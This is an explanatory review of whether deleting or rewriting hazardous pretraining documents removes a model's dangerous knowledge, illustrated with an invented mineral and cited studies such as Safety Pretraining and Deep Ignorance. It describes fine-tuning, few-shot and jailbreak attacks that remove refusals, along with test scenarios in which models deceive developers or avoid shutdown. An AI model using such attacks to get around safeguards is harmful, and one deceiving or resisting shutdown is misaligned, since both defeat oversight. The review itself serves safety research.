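# Deleting versus rewriting hazardous documents in pretraining: how to compare their effect on what a model knows

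## What does it mean to delete or rewrite a hazardous document?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it learns most of what it knows from writing that developers collect from the web. A small part of that writing is hazardous because it explains in technical detail how to do something that could hurt many people, such as making a biological weapon. Developers can delete these documents before training begins, or have another language model rewrite them, usually with warnings and some educational context. Experiments have shown that deletion reduces what a model knows about a hazardous subject, but the best-known experiment on rewriting measured how often models comply with harmful requests.

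### How training puts knowledge into a model

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The model itself is a large set of numbers called weights. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, so that the right tokens would have been a little more likely.

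A model learns facts as a by-product of this procedure, because it cannot reliably predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" unless its weights somehow encode the answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

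Many developers end pretraining with a short stage called annealing, or midtraining, on higher-quality and more specialised text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the largest open study of deletion, trained its models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then annealed them on another 50 billion. The specialised text can include a lot of science, so a developer who deletes or rewrites hazardous documents only in the main web text may miss some that matter.

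Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To get an assistant that answers questions, developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewarding it for the answers people prefer. Most models also learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning.

### Why open weights make later safeguards weak

When a company keeps a model's weights private, users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, so the company can screen requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

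Anyone with a model's weights can easily switch off a filter outside the model. They can also remove the model's refusals, which came from fine-tuning, by fine-tuning it further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo refusals. They also cite attacks in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke some of the best "unlearning" methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

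This is why researchers have become interested in intervening on the training data. Tse and colleagues argue that no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. That seems right, but an attacker with suitable text can still teach the model the subject from scratch. Researchers disagree about how much harder deletion makes this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the model's weights represent what it computes.

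### One document, treated three ways

Deletion, also called filtering, means removing the documents that a filter flags as hazardous before the model trains on them. The filter may be a list of keywords, a small classifier or a combination. Deletion is an established practice, at least in published reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) counts it among the ways to keep a model from having harmful knowledge at all, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists it as one of five current safeguards.

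Rewriting means replacing a flagged document with a version written by a language model. Developers also rewrite web text for reasons other than safety. *DataOrchestra* (2026), a study of data quality, compares several methods that use a model to clean up or expand ordinary pages. The safety version comes from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model turn unsafe web pages into lessons, podcast scripts and conversations between parent and child, with explanations of why the subject is sensitive.

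The word "rewriting" hides a distinction, and most of the difficulty comes from it. A *faithful rewrite* changes the frame and the wording but keeps the technical facts. A *detail-removing rewrite* also drops the facts that make the document hazardous. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there were a mineral called velmite, and suppose that making it glow were dangerous. (There is no such mineral, and every fact about it below is made up.)

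| Original document | Faithful rewrite | Detail-removing rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Velmite is a grey stone from the Hask hills. A piece in the bread bin stops a loaf going stale. To make velmite glow, soak it in cold pear juice for nine hours. Dry it and warm it to 41 °C, no higher. Then tap it three times with a copper spoon. If it stays dark, your juice was too fresh. Use juice at least six days old. | Today's lesson is about velmite, a grey stone from the Hask hills. A piece in the bread bin stops a loaf going stale. But glowing velmite can blind you, so never try to make it. People who did so left the stone in cold pear juice for nine hours, dried it, and warmed it to 41 °C and no further. Three taps with a copper spoon then set it glowing. Juice less than six days old left it dark. | Today's lesson is about velmite, a grey stone from the Hask hills. A piece in the bread bin stops a loaf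 going stale. Some people have treated velmite at home to make it glow. Glowing velmite can blind you, so never try to make it. If you see a piece that glows, look away and tell an adult. |

Under deletion there would be no text at all, and the harmless fact about the bread bin would go along with the recipe.

The answer to the question "How long must velmite soak before it will glow?" is nine hours, which appears in the original and the faithful rewrite but not in the detail-removing rewrite. The detail-removing rewrite still reveals that velmite can glow and that people have made it glow at home, which a model trained after deletion might never learn. Neither deletion nor rewriting changes a document that the filter missed. If another page mentions the nine hours in passing and no filter catches it, the model trains on that page unchanged.

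Real rewrites will often fall between the two. Maini and colleagues prompted the rewriting model to keep all the core ideas and to remove or rephrase anything harmful. For a web page about a historical atrocity, a model can do both, because the harm is mostly in the attitude of the text. For the velmite recipe, the two instructions conflict because the core idea is the harmful part, and it is hard to guess which one the model would follow. Their early prompts produced text that left out important details, so they revised the prompts until the rewrites kept more of the information. That makes sense for history, but with a weapons protocol, leaving out those details might have been the whole benefit of rewriting.

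### What a model knows and what it tends to do

*Knowledge* here means information that a model can draw from its weights when the question doesn't supply it. A *propensity* is something a model tends to do, such as refusing a request, complying with it, or insulting people.

A model's willingness to answer a harmful question doesn't show whether it knows the answer. Suppose one model was trained on the velmite recipe and then learned to refuse questions about it, while a second was never trained on anything about velmite but is willing to help. Asked for the recipe, the second model suggests an hour in warm water, which is useless. It may well still look worse on a common measure of safety, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model goes along with. Yet one round of fine-tuning would be enough to make the first model give the correct recipe. EleutherAI, the research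 group that co-led the *Deep Ignorance* work, makes the same point in its post about that work: a would-be bomb-maker gains little from a model that knows nothing about bombs, however willingly it answers.

The risk from weapons depends mainly on knowledge, because building a working weapon requires getting many particular facts right, while writing abusive text requires no rare information. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference also explains why deletion works better for some harms than for others. They hypothesize that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small subset of its training documents, so removing the subset removes the facts, whereas a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge. Other evidence mostly fits this hypothesis. In the review by Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains seems to give durable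 safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests does not. However, filtering also did poorly on some niche science topics, where the hypothesis would seem to predict success.

One reasonable objection to focusing on knowledge is that developers care about the behaviour users get from a model, not what the model knows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes this for dual-use information, which has both harmful and beneficial uses. A model that knew a dangerous recipe but reliably withheld it would be fine. The paper still considers filtering the safer option for now, because safeguards that reliable do not exist. Knowledge matters even more with open weights, since the user decides which propensities the model keeps.

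A model's knowledge is only part of the risk. Building a weapon also takes materials, laboratory skill and the ability to put the steps together, and a user who already has the relevant text can paste it into the prompt.

### Why researchers test harmless stand-ins

Researchers often assess a model's hazardous knowledge by testing its *proxy knowledge*, which is harmless but closely related, because a public list of hazardous questions with correct answers would help attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of proxy. A proxy can be a precursor, which a person would need to learn first; a neighbour, which is on the same topic but safe; or a component, which is one part of a larger whole. For velmite, a question about how the stone absorbs fruit juice would be a precursor. Researchers reason that a model that does badly on proxy questions is unlikely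 to have mastered the hazardous knowledge.

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, is a public test of roughly 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions, which experts wrote and then screened for sensitive information. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. A model with a high score may still be unable to help if it can't combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

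Some researchers study subjects further removed from the hazard. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing a subject during pretraining, uses ordinary medical knowledge as the material the model should not learn. This makes the work safe to run and to publish in full. But as the paper acknowledges, results on medicine in models of about a billion weights or fewer do not establish that the same trends hold for truly hazardous capabilities or for larger models. Invented facts, such as those about velmite, have the same weakness, but they appear in the training data only if the experimenter puts them there.

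### The question

With all else equal, does a model trained on rewritten documents know as little as one trained without them?

"All else equal" means that the two models have the same design, the same amount of training and the same text apart from the flagged documents. "As little" means as little as after deletion, so it isn't enough for a model trained on rewrites to know less than one trained on the originals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on the originals answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly, one trained on rewrites answers 45%, and one trained after deletion answers 26%, about what guessing would give. Rewriting has lowered the model's knowledge, but not as far as deletion has, so the answer to the question is still no. The answer could also be yes for rewrites that remove detail and no for faithful ones, so an experiment can't settle the question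 unless the experimenters record which kind they used.

Deletion removes any useful material that shares a page with the hazard, and it removes harmless pages too. Casper and colleagues point out that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many benign documents. They also list as an open problem the fields where harmful and protective knowledge are closely intertwined, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Maini and colleagues took up rewriting because removing documents outright risks losing valuable information. If a rewrite could keep the useful part of a page and leave the model as ignorant of the dangerous part as deletion does, developers would have little reason to delete.

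However, a developer who wrongly trusted rewriting could publish weights that still contain the recipe and be unable to recall them. Checking first is expensive. Bengio and colleagues say that pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Experiments can use far smaller models, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes research on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Researchers may discover a flaw in the design only after they have paid for the training runs.

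## Why might rewriting leave hazardous knowledge in place, and why might it remove it?

Experimenters are less likely to run a flawed experiment if they first work out what each view of rewriting predicts. One view is that a model trained on rewritten documents still learns the hazardous facts. The other is that rewriting prevents this about as well as deletion does. Both views depend on assumptions about how models learn and what rewriting models actually write, and researchers have tested several of these assumptions, mostly on harmless text.

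### A fact inside a warning is still text to predict

One reason rewriting might leave hazardous knowledge in place is that the training loss weights every token equally. The faithful rewrite of the velmite page still contains "nine hours", so the model learns to predict it just as it does the rest of the text. The sentence about blindness gives the model something more to learn, but it doesn't cancel what the model learns from the rest of the page.

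However, training raises the probability of "nine" given all the preceding text, which may include the warning. A model can get very good at that prediction and still fail to answer a plain question about velmite. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced this kind of failure in a small model. They pretrained it on one six-sentence biography of each of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and then asked it about the other half. It completed the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better.

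To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's employer from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. The classifiers mostly failed until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the biography's earlier sentences, when it needed to link the employer to the person.

In the same way, a model might associate the soaking time with the lesson and its warning, and fail to give it when someone asks directly. That would partly support the case for rewriting, but the nine-hour figure would still be in the weights, and anyone might be able to extract it by giving the model the opening of the lesson to continue.

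### Varied wording makes facts easier to recall

Allen-Zhu and Li fixed this failure by pretraining the model on five biographies of each person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, which raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. Different wording without the shuffling raised it to 41%. When they instead kept a single biography per person but mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half.

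Rewriting models produce this sort of text. The lessons and parent-child conversations of Maini and colleagues reword existing material, and a conversation is likely to contain questions with their answers. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting pretraining data, especially data that is rare but critical. They had useful knowledge in mind, but the method doesn't depend on the knowledge being useful. So a faithful rewrite could leave a model better at recalling a hazardous fact than the original document would have.

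However, these experiments added wordings, whereas the safety proposal replaces a document. If the velmite recipe is on one page and the developer rewrites it once, the model still trains on only one wording. It trains on more if the web holds several copies of the page and each gets its own rewrite, or if the developer asks for many versions, as some do. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a study of how to train on scarce text, used up to 32 rephrasings of each document, and its model's loss kept improving until about that number.

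Newer work supports the link between varied wording and recall. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on twenty invented facts, one after another. By the end, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if it had learned every fact from a repeated statement, and 46% if it had learned them from 24 varied examples each. But when they varied the wording of an early fact separately from the wording of the later ones, only the later wording made a clear difference to whether the model remembered the early fact. Part of the benefit of varied wording may therefore come from varied training text in general, which the web supplies whether or not anyone rewrites the hazardous page.

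### What rewriting models keep and what they drop

The argument so far has assumed that the facts survive the rewriting, and many prompts require this. The paraphrasing prompt in *KItCAT* (2026), a study of how to teach models new knowledge, instructs the rewriting model not to remove any fact. Other common prompts are less strict. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of them, including one that condenses a page but keeps its technical terms and one that summarises it.

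Rewriting might remove hazardous knowledge partly because models don't always do what the prompt asks and can leave content out. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) found that a prompted model with 4 billion weights tended to write shorter, summary-like text. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to stay close to the original. In a sample of 30,000 documents, the trained model's rewrites preserved 95% of the key points and left out up to 92% fewer than prompted models' rewrites did. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes the making of a small German language model, a rewriting model with 8 billion weights shortened 83.9 billion tokens of text to 73.3 billion, or by about 13%.

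Developers also have a reason to use small rewriting models, which are cheap to run and seem to work as well as larger ones. When Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewritten text, they saw little or no benefit from using rewriting models with more than about a billion weights. But they measured average performance on general benchmarks, and a rewriting model could do well on that measure while losing most of the exact temperatures and times.

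But shorter text need not contain fewer hazardous facts. Yu and Xiong saw their own model remove things like advertisements and page metadata, and a velmite page could lose plenty of that sort of material with the recipe intact. Omissions also have to coincide. Suppose the rewriting model drops the soaking time from a fraction $q$ of its rewrites, independently each time, and that $n$ pages contain the recipe. The chance that the soaking time survives somewhere is

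$$1 - q^n$$

With $q = 0.6$ and five pages, that is about 92%. The calculation is too pessimistic if the model drops the same kind of detail every time, such as all numbers, and checking for this requires inspecting the rewrites.

Unlike deletion, rewriting can also add facts that were not in the original document. Yu and Xiong suggest this as one reason why training on text from a rewriting model with 70 billion weights gave slightly better scores on tests of world knowledge than training on theirs. If a page about velmite says only that people soak the stone "for a while", a rewriting model that learned the exact time in its own training might write "nine hours" instead.

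### Rare facts and repeated exposure

If a hazardous detail survives rewriting in only one place, that might not be enough for a model to learn it. Such details are often rare, and O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier findings that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than knowledge they already contain. If rewriting cut the mentions of the soaking time from five to one, the model might never learn it.

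This premise is plausible, but it favors rewriting only if the rewriting model drops details, since a faithful rewrite doesn't change the number of mentions. It is also hard to estimate how many mentions a model needs. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on the single biographies between 540 and 1,350 times, so their results are weak evidence about whether a model would learn a recipe that appears on five pages. The rest of the training data probably matters too. In the same experiments, training the model on varied biographies of some people improved its answers about others who had only one biography each. A model trained on many texts about minerals may need fewer mentions of velmite than one that wasn't.

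### Ordering the details removed

Developers can tell the rewriting model what to take out instead of relying on accidental omissions. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, did this with 10,000 descriptions of invented companies. Each description named the current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and the incoming one, whose name counted as private. They had a model rewrite the descriptions without the private information, then fine-tuned small models on the rewrites.

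| Training text | Correct on public facts | Correct on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 32% | 26% |
| Rewritten descriptions | 25% | 0% |
| Descriptions redacted by a commercial detection tool | 0% | 0% |

This is the best evidence here that a rewrite that removes details can keep a model from learning the unwanted facts as well as deletion does, while preserving most of the others. But the setting was easy, because the name of an incoming chief executive is a short string in a labelled field, and a rewrite can remove the whole secret by leaving it out. A dangerous procedure is spread over many sentences, and a reader who learns from a rewrite that pear juice and gentle heat make velmite glow might find the exact time and temperature by trial and error. The experiment also used fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

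Smaller rewriting models made more mistakes. On a separate test with personal data such as identity numbers, they caught nearly as much as the large model but also altered many more harmless numbers. With hazardous text, altering too much is safer than altering too little, but it loses some of the useful information that rewriting was meant to keep. Niklaus and colleagues found that a billion weights was generally enough, but not for their most complicated prompt, and "remove the hazard and keep everything else" is also a complicated instruction.

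The same paper by Jiang and colleagues also contains evidence that rewriting can preserve knowledge. They took 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive 4chan board and had a model remove the toxicity while keeping any facts about the world. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals, more than it had before fine-tuning. The same technique had erased facts in the company case, where the prompt was different. A cautionary rewrite of a weapons protocol resembles the 4chan case if the prompt targets the tone, and the company case if the prompt specifies which details to remove.

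### Marking: the text stays and a tag is added

A developer can also put a tag in front of a hazardous passage and leave the passage unchanged. Marking falls between training on the originals and rewriting them. Because it changes only the frame, it shows the effect of the frame alone.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) call their version Token Inoculation and use a special token, a symbol that ordinary text never contains, as the tag. They gave each sentence in a collection of biology documents a hazard score, based on whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and put the token before the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold. They continued pretraining finished models on this text. Then they fine-tuned the models to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the token came just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same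 questions when the token was absent. Users never get the token, so the model should refuse hazardous questions in normal use.

In a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on harmless subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also lowered the harmless average to 47.9%.

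A model that knew nothing and guessed on four-option questions would get about 25% right. The 17.9% accuracy is lower because refusals count as wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. When Lee and colleagues supplied the token in a separate test, accuracy went back up to 80.4%. They also gave extra refusal training to a version that writes out its answers. That version then got 1.3% right without the token and 43.6% with it, compared with 42.7% for the original model on written answers.

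The method is designed to keep the knowledge. In a further experiment, models that retained more of the hazardous material were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones about viruses. That is an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who have the weights, and such an attacker could insert the token.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had already objected to an older form of marking, in which developers put quality tags before pretraining documents and use the tags to steer the finished model. They argue that such training still teaches the harmful knowledge, so jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) may bring it out. They give this as a reason to prefer deletion but did not test it. The 80.4% supports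 their claim that the knowledge stays. The evidence that jailbreaks can bring it out is weaker, since typing the token into a question, the most obvious trick, made the model refuse slightly more often.

A warning in a rewritten document could work as a loose tag, so that the model gives the recipe after text that sounds like a safety lesson but not after a plain question. An experimenter who asked only plain questions would then wrongly conclude that rewriting had removed the knowledge. Token Inoculation makes this possibility hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show what rewriting does. Its models already knew the material before it was marked, and Lee and colleagues list marking from the start of pretraining as untested. They also trained the models directly to refuse, which a rewritten document doesn't do.

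### What each side should expect to measure

Three kinds of test can separate these possibilities. In a closed-book test, the model answers questions without any supplied text, so the answers have to come from its weights. In a fine-tuning test, we train the model further, here on related text that doesn't contain the tested facts, and check whether the answers come back. In an open-book test, the model also gets a passage that contains the answer. Every model should do fairly well on this test, so the useful measure is how much the score improves over the closed-book score.

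| Test of the model trained on rewrites | If the facts are gone | If the facts are easy to recall | If the facts are tied to the cautionary frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | As low as after deletion | As high as with the originals, perhaps higher | Low on plain questions, higher when the prompt imitates a rewrite |
| Fine-tuning without the facts | No more recovery than after deletion | Little left to recover | Fast recovery |
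| Open-book | The passage adds as much as after deletion | The passage adds little | The passage adds a lot to the score on plain questions |

If the model does badly even with the passage in front of it, missing facts alone don't explain the failure. The model may have learned to decline from the warnings it was trained on, or it may read technical text poorly.

Knowledge that fine-tuning fails to recover may still be in the model. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography per person. The models memorized the text almost perfectly, but no fine-tuning setting they tried got them to answer questions about it. In 54 cases, O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, yet the statement of the fact typically kept 69% of its log-probability gain from training. Experimenters should therefore also check whether the model trained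 on rewrites assigns "velmite must soak for nine hours" a higher probability than the model trained after deletion. If it does, and a false soaking time gets no such boost, some trace of the recipe has survived.

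## What did the Safety Pretraining study find when it rewrote harmful web text?

A brief search of papers up to December 2026 found no experiment that compares rewriting with deletion on hazardous knowledge. *DETER*, from November 2026, compares deletion with suppression, in which training pushes the model away from a subject. The closest study is *Safety Pretraining*, from April 2025. Maini and colleagues trained some models without harmful web pages and others on rewritten versions of those pages, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

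### How the study scored and rewrote pages

Maini and colleagues gave every page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored a sample. To score the rest cheaply, they used both a small classifier and an open model with 7 billion weights, and kept the higher score. On pages held back for checking, this method caught 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher. With the cut-off at 3, it caught 75%.

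The scoring rubric mostly measures whether a page suits a general audience. Mild swearing scores 1, stereotypes score 3, and slurs or extremist views score 4. Detail also affects the score somewhat. Brief mentions of weapons or crimes score 3, detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and instructions for harmful actions score 5. But the rubric includes no guidance on recognising dangerous technical detail on a page that looks harmless. A scorer that detects the danger in the velmite recipe should give it a 5, while one that classifies it as a page about minerals should give it a 0. Hazardous biology could be misclassified as ordinary science in the same way.

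The researchers left pages that scored 0 unchanged. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, producing SafeWeb, a corpus of over 100 billion tokens. They converted pages that scored 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a set of dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. They then had a model turn these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

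Each rewrite used a randomly chosen prompt for a format such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a talk. The prompts instructed the model to keep the core ideas, remove anything harmful, and make every sentence safe when read on its own. "Soak the stone in pear juice for nine hours" fails that last requirement, even if warnings surround it. A model that followed the rule would have to drop the sentence or make it vague.

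One example in the paper loses details when rewritten. The original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The paper prints part of the rewrite, in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were without giving the town, the year or the number of victims.

Maini and colleagues also counted certain phrases, such as "nerve agent", before and after rewriting, and found far fewer afterwards. The count doesn't measure how many facts survived. The faithful rewrite of the velmite page still contains the whole recipe, though it has hardly any alarming phrases.

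### What happened to compliance

The main comparison is an ablation, which changes one ingredient at a time to see what each contributes. Models with 1.7 billion weights trained on different versions of the data, then all went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals.

After this tuning, a model trained on raw web text seemed about as safe as one trained with the study's safety measures. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can make a model refuse harmful requests less often. The table gives the attack success rate after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

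| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewrites of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Models trained with the harmful text deleted complied with harmful requests 5 percentage points more often than models trained on the raw text. Adding the rewrites brought the rate to 10.2 points below the rate with deletion alone. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

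The refusal dialogues and moral lessons together lowered the rate by another 13.6 points, more than the rewrites did. The paper attributes the largest gain to the moral lessons, but their 5.1-point reduction was the smallest of the three.

The study's headline drop from 38.8% to about 8% also depends on marking harmful text. The researchers inserted a special token at random places in that text during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the token. Anyone with the weights can generate text without this procedure.

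### Why the ablation doesn't settle the question

The attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, many of which take no special knowledge to fulfil. To illustrate harmful output, Maini and colleagues print answers from a similar public model, including a defamatory article about a president and a plan for a campaign to mock overweight people. Any model that writes fluent English could produce these, even if it knew nothing about weapons.

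The ablation also doesn't compare rewriting with deletion on the worst pages. Only pages that scored 1 to 3 got SafeWeb rewrites. Neither the deletion model nor the model with rewrites alone trained on pages that scored 4 or 5. If the velmite recipe had scored 5, a test of the soaking time would have found no difference between these two models. The later models would have trained on a dialogue in which someone asks how to make velmite glow and gets a polite refusal. Such a dialogue probably wouldn't mention the nine-hour soaking time.

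The paper also doesn't state how many tokens each model in the ablation was trained on. Adding a corpus as large as SafeWeb must either lengthen training or replace other text, perhaps repeated copies of the safe pages. Either change could affect a model's behaviour, so the 10.2 points may not come entirely from the rewriting.

The study did include some tests of general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model trained on raw text answered 35.2% correctly, the deletion model 34.6%, and the model with rewrites 33.0%. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but the deletion model scored only 0.6 points below the raw-text model, which is weak support for that warning.

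Every model scored between 27.1% and 28.8% on MMLU, a test of four-option questions from many academic subjects, where guessing would give 25%. Models that know so little about academic subjects would probably score near chance on WMDP-Bio too, however the hazardous pages were handled. An experiment on hazardous knowledge therefore needs models that can learn the material.

### When in pretraining to begin

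Several of the same researchers later studied whether the timing of the rewrites and refusals matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. One model got the safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages at first, one for 20% of the tokens and the other for 60%. The last trained on safe pages throughout, which amounts to deletion.

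With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, and the deletion model complied most. After fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at 20% worked best. With the token-based search, starting at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned language and general facts.

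Sam and colleagues' benchmark results are the closest thing to a direct comparison of how the two methods affect knowledge. On TriviaQA, the deletion model answered 6.0% of questions correctly, and the model trained with safety data from the start answered 12.7%. Models that began receiving safety data 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining scored 10.0% and 5.8%. If hazardous facts behaved like trivia, rewriting would leave a model knowing more of them than deletion does. That would be the intended result, since Sam and colleagues describe the aim of rewriting as keeping the model informed about a topic while discouraging unsafe use.

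However, this comparison is weak evidence because the models that started earlier also saw more refusals and more machine-written text in general, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The earlier study also found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 34.6% for deletion and 33.0% for rewriting. The deletion models in the two studies should be similar, but one answered 34.6% of the trivia questions and the other 6.0%. The researchers probably ran the test differently, so the scores are comparable only within each study.

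Timing would also matter in an experiment on hazardous knowledge. A developer who begins at 60% gives the model fewer chances to learn whatever facts the rewrites contain, so if the model knows little, the late start might be the reason.

### Attacks on the model trained after deletion

The rise in compliance after deletion seems to conflict with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, where deletion lowered knowledge of a hazardous subject and the effect lasted through a lot of fine-tuning. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining* in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*. One was the standard model, and the other had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. They did not attack a model trained on rewrites.

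In the fine-tuning attacks, the researchers trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In a few-shot attack, they put examples of compliance into the prompt before the real request. They also ran automated searches for a phrase, or a change to a model's internal activity, that would make the model comply. They then tested the models on 250 held-out requests.

Filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and substantially more vulnerable to the few-shot attack. The automated searches had little success on any of the models. A defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity, worked well. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a kind of rewriting, in which another model changed harmful answers so that they still complied with the request but gave wrong instructions. Training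 on these answers did little to stop the attacks.

They interpret these results as support for their hypothesis that deletion is effective against precise knowledge but not against propensities. If they are right, Maini and colleagues' argument that a model needs some exposure to harmful text holds only for propensities.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the appendix is only indirect evidence for it. In the biology tests, models with 6.9 billion weights and no instruction tuning answered multiple-choice questions, while the attacks used small instruction-tuned models that wrote free answers. The type of harm was therefore only one of several differences. The attack results also reflected more than propensity, because the automated grading depended partly on how correct and specific the answers were. A cleaner test would delete text about one subject, then use the same models to measure both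 what they know about it and how readily they answer questions about it.

### Does deletion fail to change propensities?

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic pages made a model less likely to write toxic text and worse at recognising it. This goes against a strong version of the hypothesis, which would predict that deletion has no effect on propensities.

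Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how toxic pretraining text affects a model's response to further training. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. For each mixture they trained two models from different random starting points. Without later treatment, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. But the models trained on some 4chan text responded better to attempts to make them less toxic.

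These attempts included preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, strong steering brought the clean model down to 19.8 and a model trained with 10% toxic data down to 2.6, but the second model lost more of its ability to predict ordinary text. Beyond 10%, the benefit of toxic data began to shrink.

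Li and colleagues found a likely reason by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could tell toxic from harmless text more accurately in a model trained on 4chan. Such a model seems to represent toxicity more distinctly, so toxicity is easier to suppress without disturbing everything else. But if the weights are open, anyone can run the model without the steering and get the more toxic output.

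The strongest evidence on adding text, as opposed to removing it, concerns how models behave when they play the part of an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on four versions of the data:

- ordinary web text
- the same text without most documents about AI
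- ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave badly
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that face a difficult choice and behave well

The invented documents made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. On scenarios related to the invented documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Deletion lowered this to 31%. The documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%, and those about good behaviour lowered it to 9%.

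The researchers had written the documents to match these scenarios, so the 9% might reflect little more than training on similar cases. They also tested scenarios for which they had written no documents. On those, the good examples still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while deletion lowered it to 22%. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one pretraining run per version, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

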